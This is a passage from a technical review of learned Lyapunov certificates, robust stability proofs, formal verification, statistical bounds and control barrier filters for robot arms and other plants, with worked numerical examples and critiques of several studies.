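u = u₀ − [max(0, b·u₀ − c + Lδ)/|b|²]·b,

where L is the largest |∇V| in the operating region and δ the largest error of the learned model. According to their robust stability theorem, V then falls at a rate of at least αV on the true plant, and so decays exponentially, for as long as the state remains in the region.

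The proof is the chain-rule bound above, and it is sound wherever some command satisfies the condition. No command satisfies it at the target unless δ = 0, because V and its gradient are zero there, which makes a, b and c zero and reduces the condition to 0 ≤ −Lδ. Cirrincione and Fagiolini require the uncontrolled motion to decrease V with the extra margin wherever b = 0, but this requirement also fails at the target unless δ = 0. Their robust theorem therefore covers only a perfect model in a region that contains the target. If the region excludes a ball around the target, the proof still works outside the ball and shows that a state that stays in the region approaches the ball.

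The choice of state also causes a problem, even with a perfect model. The vector x contains the joint angles as well as the tracking errors, so V is zero only when the angles are zero too. In the experiments, the arm follows a sinusoidal reference, so its angles keep changing even when tracking is perfect, and V is at least ε times their squared size. V therefore cannot decay to zero on this task, and the decrease condition must fail at some point in a long run.

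The numbers L and δ are also hard to obtain. The theorem requires the largest model error in the region, but training gives only a root-mean-square error. If the arm's model were wrong by 1 in a band of tilts 0.001 wide and exact over the rest of a range of width 1, the root-mean-square error would be only 0.03. Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge this gap. They suggest raising α above Lδ to preserve the decrease in V. Since the true dV/dt is at most −αV + Lδ, this condition alone guarantees a decrease only where V is at least 1. In the running example, V = x² never exceeds 0.25 in the range where the filter works, so the condition does not guarantee a decrease anywhere in that range.

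δ covers only errors in f, because g is treated as known from the arm's inertia matrix. An unknown payload changes that matrix and therefore g.

### The payload tests

The main test used a simulated arm with two links, each 1 metre long and weighing 1 kilogram. The arm followed its reference for 5 seconds while carrying one of eight payloads, under normal friction and under friction with coefficients five times as high. Five random seeds for each combination gave 80 runs. The table lists the root-mean-square tracking error in radians for six of the payloads:

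| Payload | Normal friction, Slotine–Li | Normal friction, with learned parts | High friction, Slotine–Li | High friction, with learned parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.500 | 22.1 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| 0.2 kg | 0.418 | 3.60 | 0.400 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 kg | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.405 | 0.209 |
| 0.6 kg | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| 0.8 kg | 0.518 | 0.637 | 0.467 | 0.650 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 0.861 |

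With a 0.4-kilogram payload, the learned parts halved the error, but they improved on the classical controller in only three of the 16 combinations. With no payload and normal friction, the error was 22.1 radians, or three and a half full turns, even though training had included arms without a payload.

The study's text is more favourable than its table. For 0.2 kilograms and high friction, the text gives an error of 0.272, an improvement of 32%, while the table gives 0.917, more than twice the classical controller's error. Only 60 of the 80 runs had a payload of at least 0.4 kilograms, but the text reports that the arm never lost tracking in 80 such runs. The training samples were drawn around five payloads that average 0.74 kilograms, but the text describes 0.4 kilograms as the centre of the training distribution.

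An earlier version of the controller, trained on payloads of up to 0.8 kilograms, behaved almost the opposite way. It improved on the classical law by 17% with no payload and by 11% at 0.2 kilograms, but did worse than that law from 0.4 kilograms upward. The method can therefore work on a light arm. In a separate test without friction or payload, a newly trained controller reduced the error from 0.531 to 0.409.

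### The margin in the ablation

Cirrincione and Fagiolini also switched the parts of their controller on and off, with α fixed at 1. They tested each configuration on the same range of payloads and reported the errors at 0.4 kilograms:

| Parts added to Slotine–Li | Error, normal friction | Error, high friction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| Policy | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| Policy, filter with a standard V | 0.397 | 0.374 |
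| Policy, learned model, filter with a standard V | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| Policy, learned model, filter with the learned V | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| The same with a margin of 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.452 |

Most of the improvement under normal friction came from the learned Lyapunov function V. Adding the margin made the controller worse than the classical law alone. The paper concludes from the ablation that the learned model has no effect on tracking, but with the standard V and high friction, the model lowered the tracking error from 0.374 to 0.327.

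They attribute the harm to under-correction, arguing that the margin leaves fewer torques to choose from. A likelier cause is over-correction near states with little leverage, as in the arm with a constant margin. By their own formula, a margin of 0.5 enlarges the correction by 0.5/|b| when the filter is active. At |b| = 0.05 that is 10 newton-metres, as much as the policy may add to a joint.

The margin was also far too small. They estimate that L could be as large as 600. At that value, a margin of 0.5 covers an error of only 0.5/600, or less than 0.001 radians per second squared, in the model's prediction of a joint's acceleration. The change from normal to high friction alone adds as much as 2 newton-metres of dry friction per joint, which causes a change in acceleration on the order of 1 radian per second squared. The learned model would have to predict that change almost perfectly for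 the margin to cover the remaining error.

They attribute the failure with no payload to the division by |b|² near states where ∇V is almost zero, which turns small numerical errors into large torques. This can happen, but a small gradient alone is not enough to cause it. The size of the correction is the shortfall in the decrease condition divided by |b|. For the arm without a margin, the shortfall shrinks even faster than |b| near upright, so the correction stays small. It becomes large only where the shortfall does not shrink with |b|, for example near states away from the target where b = 0 and the uncontrolled motion fails to decrease V fast enough. The payload tests used no margin, so the margin cannot have caused this failure.

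They switched the filter off where |b|² is below about 0.001, so every command passes in those states, whether or not V decreases. This reduced the instability but did not remove it, and they suspect that the policy contributes. They report ablation results only for 0.4 kilograms, and these do not separate the policy's contribution to this failure from the filter's.

### A filter that keeps the policy in place

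The study's second robot was a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm carrying up to 5 kilograms. Here the baseline was a computed-torque controller, which uses the arm's equations and the simulator's exact mass matrix to calculate the torques for the desired motion. Its tracking error was 0.162 radians. After 40 episodes of training from scratch, the controller with the learned parts had an error of 0.165 radians, and the filter changed the command in 36% of steps. Cirrincione and Fagiolini expected no gain, since an exact model leaves the policy little to correct.

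They then restarted training from an intermediate checkpoint under nine variations of the reward and the test conditions. All nine runs ended with errors between 0.178 and 0.186 and the filter active in about 70% of steps. Even the reward that had worked from a fresh start gave an error of 0.178 from the checkpoint. They think V had adapted to the policy that generated its training data, and that the filter then corrected any departure from that policy. They recommend retraining V from scratch whenever the task or the reward changes. A true CLF would remain valid for any new policy, but a learned V can fit the data of one policy so closely that the filter blocks better ones.

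In their companion paper on friction with memory, Cirrincione and Fagiolini treat the 70% as a problem of scaling to larger robots. The fresh start with 36% on the same robot suggests that size is not the only cause.

One of the nine variations gave the nominal model a 30% mass error. Its result fell in the same narrow range as the others, but it too started from the unfavourable checkpoint. The Panda tests therefore do not show how much an inaccurate model would harm a well-trained filter.

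### Learning the error in dV/dt

Instead of covering the model error with a margin, a designer can try to measure it. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, gave an early method that learns only the part of the error that affects V. For a control-affine plant,

true dV/dt = computed dV/dt + p(x)·u + q(x),

where p comes from the error in g and q from the error in f. However many state variables the plant has, p has one component per motor and q is a single number. For their planar model of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances upright, this meant learning two functions instead of four.

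The method alternates between running the machine and correcting the controller. After each run, a program computes the Lyapunov function V along the recorded motion, differentiates it numerically, and trains two networks to predict the difference between this measured dV/dt and the model's prediction. A quadratic program then uses the corrected dV/dt to adjust the commands of a simple starting controller. The first runs apply only 1% of this adjustment, and the share rises to 99% over 20 runs as the estimate improves.

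The runs must also include random variation in the commands. Suppose the arm's motor delivers only 80% of the commanded torque, and every recorded command was u = −2x. The true error in dV/dt is −0.4xu, which equals 0.8x² in all the data. A network could fit these data equally well with p = 0 and q = 0.8x². If the controller applied u = −4x, the true error would be 1.6x², but the network would still predict 0.8x². Taylor and colleagues therefore added random noise of up to 20% of the command's size in the early runs.

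The simulated Segway's parameters differed from the model's by up to 10%. With the uncorrected model, the CLF program failed to follow the desired tilt, and the Segway ended up leaning the wrong way. After 20 runs, the corrected controller followed the desired tilt better than both this program and the starting controller. Ten repetitions of the whole procedure gave similar results.

Errors in the learned p also cause trouble near the target, where ∇V and p are small and even a small absolute error can be large relative to p. Taylor and colleagues added a slack variable, penalised less as the leverage shrinks, to allow violations of the decrease condition close to the target. They also penalised sudden changes in the command to prevent chatter. In practice, the state then stayed near the desired motion instead of converging to it.

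The method assumes that the V built from the wrong model is still a CLF for the real plant. This holds for moderate parameter errors but fails for the arm with a slow motor, where no correction to dV/dt can make V = x² a CLF for the real plant. The method also gives no bound on the networks' remaining error, so a designer still needs a margin, though learning can reduce it.

### Transferring a decrease from the model to the plant

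*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* gives theorems that keep track of such remaining errors. They concern the parameters of a probability distribution over states, but the main argument also works for a single state x. Let F̂(x) be the next state according to the model and F(x) the true next state under the same policy. Suppose a function V̂ decreases on the model:

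V̂(F̂(x)) ≤ V̂(x) − σ(x).

Let U be the function that is to certify the true plant. Suppose that U and V̂ differ by at most Δ₁ anywhere in the region, and that replacing F̂(x) with F(x) changes U by at most Δ₂. Then

U(F(x)) ≤ U(F̂(x)) + Δ₂ ≤ V̂(F̂(x)) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ ≤ V̂(x) − σ(x) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ ≤ U(x) − σ(x) + 2Δ₁ + Δ₂.

U therefore falls wherever σ(x) exceeds 2Δ₁ + Δ₂. If the policy acts on an estimated state, this threshold gains a third term, the largest change that the estimation error can cause in U at the next step. As with disturbances, the theorems guarantee convergence to the target itself only if the errors are zero or shrink enough near the target.

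For the arm under u = −2x with commands held for 0.1 units of time, the model predicts a next tilt of 0.895x, so V = x² falls by 0.199x². Δ₁ is zero because the model and plant share the same V. A push of up to 0.1 moves the next tilt by up to 0.0105, which changes V by up to 0.0095 at tilts up to 0.5. This largest error is Δ₂. The theorem applies it at every state, so it guarantees a decrease only at tilts above 0.22, although the arm settles within 0.1. Using the error at each tilt separately gives exactly 0.1.

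The study's worked example, a linear plant with one state variable, has the same weakness, because the theorems guarantee a decrease in V only outside sets that are much larger than those in which the learned controllers settle. Computing the error terms also required the true model, which a designer with an approximate model does not have. Another theorem avoids the model by using an estimate of the change in V taken directly from recorded transitions, much as Taylor and colleagues do, but it needs a bound on the largest error of that estimate over the whole region. The study also trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but did not compute any of these certificates for them.

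## How a learned certificate is checked

The theorems so far assume that V meets the decrease condition at every state in a region. For V = x², a line of algebra proves this. If V is a neural network with thousands of weights, developers need other evidence, and they use the word "certificate" whether this evidence is strong or weak.

Checking a certificate without a filter means proving that the Lyapunov function V decreases under the policy's own command at every state. A filter reduces this to proving that some allowed command meets the decrease condition at each state, so the policy can be a network of any size.

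The faulty arm controller from earlier outputs u = −2x except at tilts between 0.303 and 0.304, where it outputs +1. With V = x² and α = 2, the violation at a state is max(0, dV/dt + 2V). The violation is about 0.98 inside the band and zero everywhere else, so its average over tilts from −0.5 to 0.5 is only about 0.001.

### Penalties in training

The weakest evidence for a certificate is that training penalised violations of its conditions. *MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) does this without a model of the plant. Using recorded sequences of states, it penalises V for lying outside the range from α₁|x|² to α₂|x|², or for exceeding (1 − α₃)^k times its starting value after k steps. The paper uses the trained V to guide the policy's learning, and acknowledges that a neural certificate lacks the strict guarantees of analytical methods.

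A low average penalty does not rule out a serious fault. For the faulty arm controller, it would be only 0.001.

### Tests on sampled states

After training, a developer can draw new states and check the condition at each one. A randomly drawn tilt between −0.5 and 0.5 has a 0.1% chance of falling in the faulty band, so a test with 1,000 tilts misses the band 37% of the time, while one with 10,000 almost always finds it. If all N sampled states pass, the failing share of the region is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, by the earlier bound for trials without a failure.

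The size of the fault this allows depends on the number of state variables. With one variable, a millionth of the region is an interval a millionth as long as the whole range, but with six it can be a box that spans a tenth of every variable's range.

A small share of failing states can also spoil a large share of runs. The faulty band covers 0.1% of the tilts between −0.5 and 0.5, but it stops every undisturbed run that starts above it, and about 20% of the starting tilts are above it.

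### Formal verification

A formal verifier has to show that the condition holds at every state in the region, not only at the sampled ones. One method, branch and bound, computes bounds on dV/dt over a whole box of states. For the arm under u = −2x, dV/dt = 2x(x + u). If x is between 0.12 and 0.3, then u is between −0.6 and −0.24. A program that treats x and u as independent gets an upper bound of 0.06 for x + u and 0.036 for dV/dt. The true dV/dt is negative throughout the box, but this bound is too loose to prove it. The program therefore splits the box at x = 0.21 and computes a bound for each half. The new upper bounds on dV/dt are about −0.007 and −0.05, so both halves pass.

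With this calculation, a box of positive tilts passes only if its upper end is less than twice its lower end. Four boxes can cover the tilts from 0.05 to 0.5, but no finite number can cover every positive tilt down to upright. Developers therefore often exclude a small ball around the target from the check or use a separate argument there.

Tighter limits let larger boxes pass the check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives limits on the second and third derivatives of V and uses them in a branch-and-bound program designed for GPUs. The program was substantially faster than earlier methods that ran on CPUs or used only limits on function values. The study tested it on six simulated plants with disturbances whose size depends on the state.

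Solvers over the real numbers, such as dReal, search for a state that violates the condition. If dReal reports that no such state exists, the condition is proved. Otherwise, it reports only that some state violates the condition when the inequalities are relaxed by a small amount δ, which can be a false alarm. For the arm, dV/dt = −2x², where x is the tilt, so with δ = 0.001 the solver can raise a false alarm at any tilt below about 0.022.

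Mixed-integer programs avoid this relaxation when every network uses ReLU neurons, which output max(0, y) for an input y. Such a neuron has two linear branches, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 selects between them. Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues, in *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic*, use a solver to find the largest value of

V(F(x, π(x))) − (1 − ε)V(x)

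over the region, where F gives the next state and ε is the required decrease per step. If this maximum is zero or less, V has passed. If not, the solver returns the worst state, and the training program adjusts the networks to reduce the violation there.

Everything in this program must be piecewise linear, including the plant, so Abdelgawad and colleagues model their pendulum and their path-following unicycle with small ReLU networks. The proof applies to these models, and any difference from the real plant is a model error like those discussed earlier. The pendulum's plant model and policy together have 15 neurons, and V has 20 and appears twice, so the program has about 55 on-off variables. These have up to 3.6 × 10¹⁶ combinations, but the solver can rule out most of them in groups.

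Sampled runs are weaker evidence than exact checks, but training the networks on them before starting the exact checks can make the proof faster to obtain. When Abdelgawad and colleagues did this, the total training time for the pendulum fell from 34 minutes to under 2 minutes.

*Hyperlyve* (2026) handles smooth plants without replacing them with a network. In a V with one layer of ReLU neurons, each neuron switches branches along a flat surface. These surfaces divide the state space into cells, and V is linear within each cell, which simplifies the check. The method is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts V if and only if V is valid. A hundred neurons can create up to 5,051 cells with two state variables, but about 1.3 billion with six. A follow-up, *Hyperlyve: Parallelized Enumeration and Exact Lyapunov Stability Certification for Deep ReLU Networks* (November 2026), extends the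 approach to networks with several layers.

### The size of verified plants

The computation needed for verification rises steeply with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and 10¹² for twelve. Verifiers split boxes only where necessary, but the growth remains a problem.

The largest plants with formally verified neural certificates appear to be quadrotors. Long and colleagues verified one that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Abdelgawad and colleagues mention a three-dimensional quadrotor, which has 12 state variables in the usual rigid-body model, as an example where training with mixed-integer programs takes hours. In July 2026, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* still described verification in very high dimensions as an open problem.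 Cirrincione and Fagiolini did not formally verify the 35-variable V they trained for the Panda arm.

A simpler structure makes it possible to check larger plants. Tsai and colleagues use matrix inequalities to cover all states of their quadcopter model, which has 14 error components, without dividing the states into boxes.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Verifiers usually analyse a network in exact or high-precision arithmetic, but the robot's computer may use 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, in which case the deployed network computes a slightly different function from the verified one. If the arm's torque command uses 8 bits to cover the range from −1 to 1, rounding changes it by up to 0.004. This has the same effect as a push of that size, so under u = −2x the arm stays within 0.004 of upright but may not converge to it.

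Rounding error can be a larger problem for a filter that computes V. Designers often make V zero at the target by subtracting the network's output there from its output at the current state. If both outputs are near 1, 32-bit arithmetic can resolve differences down to about 10⁻⁷, and 16-bit arithmetic down to about 0.001. For a V shaped like x², rounding error therefore dominates the computed value at tilts below about 0.0003 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.03 in 16-bit.

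A designer can allow for rounding by verifying the condition outside a small ball around the target, with a margin larger than the effect of rounding. The verifier also rounds, and mixed-integer solvers accept small violations of their constraints, so a reported maximum of exactly zero is weaker evidence than a clearly negative one.

### Letting V rise for a few steps

Long and colleagues relax the decrease condition itself, because a V that falls at every step is hard to find for an already trained policy. They require

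s₁V(x₁) + s₂V(x₂) + … + s_M V(x_M) < V(x),

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states under the policy, and the weights sᵢ are non-negative and sum to at least 1. With M = 1 and s₁ = 1, this is the ordinary condition.

At least one of the next M values of V must be lower than the current one, because otherwise the weighted sum could not be lower. The proof of asymptotic stability uses this to pick out a sequence of states with decreasing V, each at most M steps after the last. Between these states, the distance to the target can grow by only a limited factor per step. Part of the proof assumes that this distance falls whenever V does, which is not true in general, but an argument using sublevel sets fixes this gap.

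For example, suppose a closed loop takes the state (y, z) to (0.5z, 1.2y), and V = y² + z². From (1, 0), V goes from 1 to 1.44 and then to 0.36. The ordinary condition fails at the first step because V rises. With M = 2 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted sum of the next two values is 0.58, which is less than the starting value of 1, so the relaxed condition holds from this state, and it also holds from every other state.

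For constant weights that sum to 1, the relaxed condition also provides an ordinary Lyapunov function:

W(x) = V(x) + (s₂ + … + s_M)V(x₁) + … + s_M V(x_{M−1}).

Over one step, W changes by exactly the weighted sum minus V(x), so it always falls. In the example, W = V(x) + 0.8V(x₁) goes from 2.15 to 1.73. Long and colleagues propose a similar function that multiplies the later values of V by powers of a small number β, but their function can rise. In the example, their conditions allow β = 0.1, and with that value the function rises from 1.14 to 1.48.

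The relaxed condition with constant weights therefore cannot certify any policy that lacks an ordinary Lyapunov function. Its advantage is that training only has to find a simple V, while the simulated steps supply the rest of W.

Long and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the plant x_next = 2x + u. The policy minimises the sum of x² + u² over all steps, discounted by a factor γ per step. The lowest cost from x is Px², where P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP), and the resulting closed loop is

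x_next = 2x/(1 + γP).

This is stable exactly when γP > 1, or equivalently γ > 1/3. An earlier test adds a quadratic term to the cost Px² and uses a matrix inequality to prove that the sum falls at every step. It certifies the policy only for γ above 0.81. Long and colleagues' two-step version, with weights of 0.77 and 0.23, certifies it for γ above 0.62, and larger M brings the threshold closer to 1/3.

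At γ = 0.5, the state shrinks by 28% per step, so x² falls at every step and meets the ordinary decrease condition. The earlier one-step test fails to detect this because it replaces the discounted cost with a larger, undiscounted one. The example shows that the multi-step test is better than this one-step test, but not that every one-step method fails.

### Sampled and verified results

For policies from reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues build V from the policy's value function, a network already trained to predict future cost or reward. They add a second network as a correction, plus a small multiple of |x|². A third network sets the weights at each state.

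They tested policies from three learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum with M = 15, and from two on a cart-pole with M = 20. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy has to swing it back and forth first. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole. The samples excluded balls around the target of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole. If they drew the states uniformly, then with 95% confidence the condition fails in less than 0.03% of the sampled region for the pendulum and 0.0003% for the cart-pole. The cart-pole has four state variables, so the condition could still fail throughout a box that covers 4% of each variable's range.

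These results are sampled tests, not formal proofs. A proof would have to cover 15 or 20 successive applications of the policy and the plant, and Long and colleagues say that verifying such networks remains computationally difficult. They did obtain proofs for much smaller policies, with eight neurons per layer, which they trained together with V. They fixed the weights and used values of M up to 3. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on a network's output and splits the problem where these limits are too loose. The table gives the volume of the verified set of starting states:

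| Plant | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | Share of the searched box at M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 | 16% |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 66% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 | 4% |

The verified volume more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10% for the other two plants. Verification also took longer as M increased.

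Under the relaxed condition, the sublevel set of V is no longer invariant. A run that starts in the set still converges to the target, but it can leave the set on the way. With a weight of 0.2 on the next step, V can rise almost fivefold in that step. The verifier checks that the next M states stay within the larger box, so the state cannot leave the box.

The relaxed condition also doesn't suit a filter that checks one command at a time, because whether a command is acceptable depends on the commands that follow it. The proof assumes that they all come from the same policy.

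### A bound from finitely many samples

Cirrincione and Fagiolini try to turn sampled tests into a guarantee for a whole region. They assume that the violation is Lipschitz, so that it cannot change much between nearby states. According to their bound, with probability at least 1 − η,

largest violation ≤ average sampled violation + C·(ln(1/η)/N)^(1/(d+2)),

where N is the number of samples, d is the number of state variables, and C depends on the size of the region and on how fast the violation can change.

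Cirrincione and Fagiolini call the rate vacuous for d above 10. Their two-joint arm has d = 10, so halving the second term takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many samples. With 100,000 samples and 95% confidence, that term is still 0.42C. For the Panda arm, with d = 35, halving it takes about 137 billion times as many samples.

The bound is also incorrect. It limits the largest violation to the average violation plus a term that vanishes as N grows. The faulty arm controller is a counterexample. (Smoothing the edges of its band makes the violation Lipschitz and hardly changes the numbers.) As N grows, the bound approaches 0.001, but the largest violation is still about 0.98. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average strays from the true average, but the proof uses it to limit the difference between the sample average and the violation at a single state.

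Using the largest sampled violation would repair the argument. If every state is within a distance r of some sample, the violation anywhere is at most the largest sampled violation plus Lr, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with d. Cirrincione and Fagiolini use the sampled maximum in a related test for states where the command does not affect the rate of change of V. That test requires a + αV, plus a positive allowance for the gaps between samples, to be at most zero. But a + αV is zero at the target, so densely sampled states cannot pass unless the test excludes a ball around the target.

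### From single steps to whole runs

A low failure probability at each step can still mean a high one for the whole run. At 1,000 steps per second, an hour contains 3.6 million steps. If each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of violating the decrease condition, the chance of an hour without any violation is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,600,000 ≈ e^(−3.6) ≈ 2.7%.

For 99% of such hours to pass without a violation, the chance per step would have to be below about 3 in a billion.

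Real violations are rarely independent, because consecutive states are close together. If one run in a million violated the condition at every step and the others never did, the per-step rate would again be one in a million, but nearly every run would pass. The per-step rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many runs will have violations. A single violation also doesn't always lead to a crash, since V may rise briefly and then fall again.

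Han and colleagues account for the dependence between steps by treating each run as one sample. In their analysis, the probability that the sampled average change in V is too optimistic by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of runs. This part of the bound does not depend on the length of the runs. Their theorem can rely on an average because its conclusion is also about an average. It concludes mean-square stability, which means that the mean squared distance to the target tends to zero. The probability stated in the theorem is the confidence in this conclusion given the data, not the share of runs that succeed.

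### Conformal bounds on whole runs

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks, to bound the probability of failure over a whole run of fixed length T. Suppose a developer performs 99 runs from randomly drawn starting states and records the largest model error in each. The largest error in a new run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so with probability at least 95% it is no greater than the 95th smallest recorded error.

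The controller adds the margin r|∇V| to the decrease condition, where r is a bound on model error derived from the largest error recorded in each run. This margin is enough for any run whose model error stays below r throughout. Because r is derived from these maximums, the probability that the bound holds applies to the run as a whole.

But adding the margin changes the policy, and the new policy can reach states and give commands for which the model error may be larger. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example with a barrier function meant to keep x at or above zero. Their model is dx/dt = u, but the plant obeys dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so the command acts in the wrong direction. Under a constant command of −0.3, every run is safe. With T = 2 and a 90% level, these runs give a margin of r = 1.34. The controller with this margin gives positive commands, which increase x in the model but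 decrease it on the plant, and every run leaves the safe set.

The remedy is to change the policy gradually, collect new runs after each change, and allow for the error the next change could cause. If changing the margin by some amount can change a run's largest model error by at most κ times that amount, the next margin has to satisfy

r_next ≥ q + κ|r_next − r|,

where q is the conformal value from the latest runs. For κ = 0.2 and r = 0.10, a measured q of 0.12 gives a new margin of 0.125, and a measured q of 0.08 gives 0.083. If κ is below 1/3, the margins settle close to a fixed value, up to sampling error. But the general formula for κ grows exponentially with T, so the method suits short runs better than long ones.

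Also, if r is positive, the stability theorem cannot apply to a region that contains the target. The theorem assumes a continuous policy that meets the condition with the margin at every state in the region. For the arm, a margin of this kind made the required torque jump at upright. The same happens with any smooth V, because the modelled motion would have to cross every level surface of V inwards at a speed of at least r, however close to the target. The theorem's argument still holds outside a ball around the target until the run enters the ball. The corresponding safety theorem does not have this problem.

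The number of runs limits how small a failure probability the method can establish. The basic version needs at least 19 runs for a failure probability of 5% and 999,999 for one in a million. The version that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use for changing policies also includes a confidence level for the data, and needs at least 600 runs for a 5% failure probability with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only runs of length T whose starting states come from the same distribution as in the tests. It may not cover a robot that continues after T, because the next run starts wherever the last one ended.

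## Why a stable system can still be unsafe or pursue the wrong goal

Even a correct proof that V decreases shows only that the state approaches the target. When people call a robot certified, they often also mean that it never enters a forbidden state and that its target is one they want. Stability, safety and a suitable goal are separate properties, and a robot can have any one without the other two.

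Suppose the arm starts at a tilt of 0.3, its operator wants it upright, and it would hit a glass at a tilt of 0.5:

| Control law | What the arm does | Stable | Safe | Right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 − 2(x − 0.6), after someone enters the wrong target | Heads for a tilt of 0.6 and hits the glass | Yes | No | No |
| Torque that swings the arm between 0.2 and 0.4 | Never settles | No | Yes | No |
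| −0.5x, aimed at upright but too weak | Tips over and hits the glass after 1 unit of time | No | No | Yes |

Under the first law, V = (x − 0.6)² falls at a rate of 2V, so a filter built on this V passes every command, including the ones that drive the arm into the glass.

### Crossing a forbidden zone while V falls

A stable robot with the right target can also be unsafe. Suppose a robot hand moves in a plane with velocity u, so that dx/dt = u, toward a target at the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, study this layout with V = 3x₁² + x₂²/2. Under the law u = (−6x₁, −x₂), V falls at a rate of at least 2V from every state. Yet the same law would carry a hand that starts at (0, 6) into the obstacle at t = 0.29 and out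 the other side at t = 1.39.

A control barrier function (CBF) adds the missing condition. It is a function h that is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and for which some command at every safe state gives

dh/dt ≥ −βh, with a constant β > 0.

By the same argument as in the comparison lemma, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−βt), so a state that starts safe stays safe. The hand may approach the obstacle, but the maximum allowed speed of approach falls to zero as h does. For the round obstacle, h can be (d² − 1.5²)/2, where d is the hand's distance from the obstacle's centre. The condition is linear in u, so a filter can enforce it with the same formula as the decrease condition. It also depends on the model, the motor and the sampling period in the same way.

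A CBF does not require progress. In this example, u = 0 satisfies the condition at every safe state, so a hand that never moves stays safe.

### Combining a CLF with a CBF

No control input satisfies both the decrease condition and the barrier condition at the point (0, 4.5), which is on the far side of the obstacle from the target. There V = 10.1, and with α = 1 the decrease condition requires u₂ ≤ −2.25, while the barrier condition requires u₂ ≥ 0.

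The usual remedy is the one in the spacecraft controller, which relaxes only the decrease of V:

minimise |u|² + pδ², subject to dV/dt ≤ −V + δ and dh/dt ≥ −h.

At (0, 4.5), the solution is u = 0 and δ = 10.1, so the hand stands still in front of the obstacle while the solver reports success at every step. Reis and colleagues prove that such unwanted equilibria exist and can be asymptotically stable, which means the hand returns to them after a small push. In their simulation, even a hand that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, ends up there.

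The equilibrium is stable because the hand has to move sideways to get around the obstacle, and V rises steeply in that direction. Any route out would first raise V from 10.1 to about 12.2. (Reis and colleagues state a stability condition that compares the curvature of V with that of h in all directions. This example meets it only along the obstacle's edge, which is enough because the barrier condition already controls motion across the edge.) With the rounder function V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, the equilibrium remains but becomes a saddle. A hand that starts exactly on the line behind the obstacle still gets stuck, but one that starts slightly to the side slides past.

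Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, show that the relaxed program can also create unwanted equilibria away from any obstacle. The arm that settled at a tilt of 0.05 under a relaxed decrease condition is an example. Their modified program removes these equilibria from the interior of the safe set, but some can remain on the set's boundary.

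Dropping the CLF and applying a barrier filter to a stabilising controller does not solve the problem either. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show that any equilibria the filter adds lie on the boundary of the safe set, at points where its correction exactly cancels the controller's motion into the obstacle. Changing the barrier function that describes the safe set, or tuning β, does not move these points. In the plane, under suitable conditions, a bounded obstacle produces an odd number of them, and therefore at least one. The hand under u = (−6x₁, −x₂) has three, the stable one at (0, 4.5) and two saddles at about (±1.4, 3.6). Mestres and colleagues also found filtered systems whose state grows without limit or circles forever, even though the unfiltered controller converges from every starting point.

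No choice of V removes every such point. Sontag explains why with the example of a dog that must run around an obstacle to reach a cat. At some position the dog must choose left or right, so its direction jumps there. The underlying result is John Milnor's theorem that, under smooth feedback, the region of attraction of a stable target has the same topology as the whole space. A plane with a hole in it has a different topology.

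A designer can still avoid the stable traps. Reis and colleagues rotate V about the target as the hand nears the obstacle, and every run in their simulations then reached the target. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, extend the analysis to several obstacles and change the shape of V smoothly. Avoiding the saddles requires a controller with memory. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) presents one that stores a logic variable, which could record which side the robot is passing on, and uses it to switch between feedback laws.

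### Filters for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions, usually in chunks of several actions. Run-time filters for these models mostly use barriers because a CLF needs a target state, and an instruction such as "put the sponge into the basket" seldom defines one. Many final positions of the sponge would do. The hand may also have to move away from the basket first to fetch the sponge, which would raise any V that measures the distance to the basket. A barrier needs only the positions and shapes of the things to avoid, which cameras can supply.

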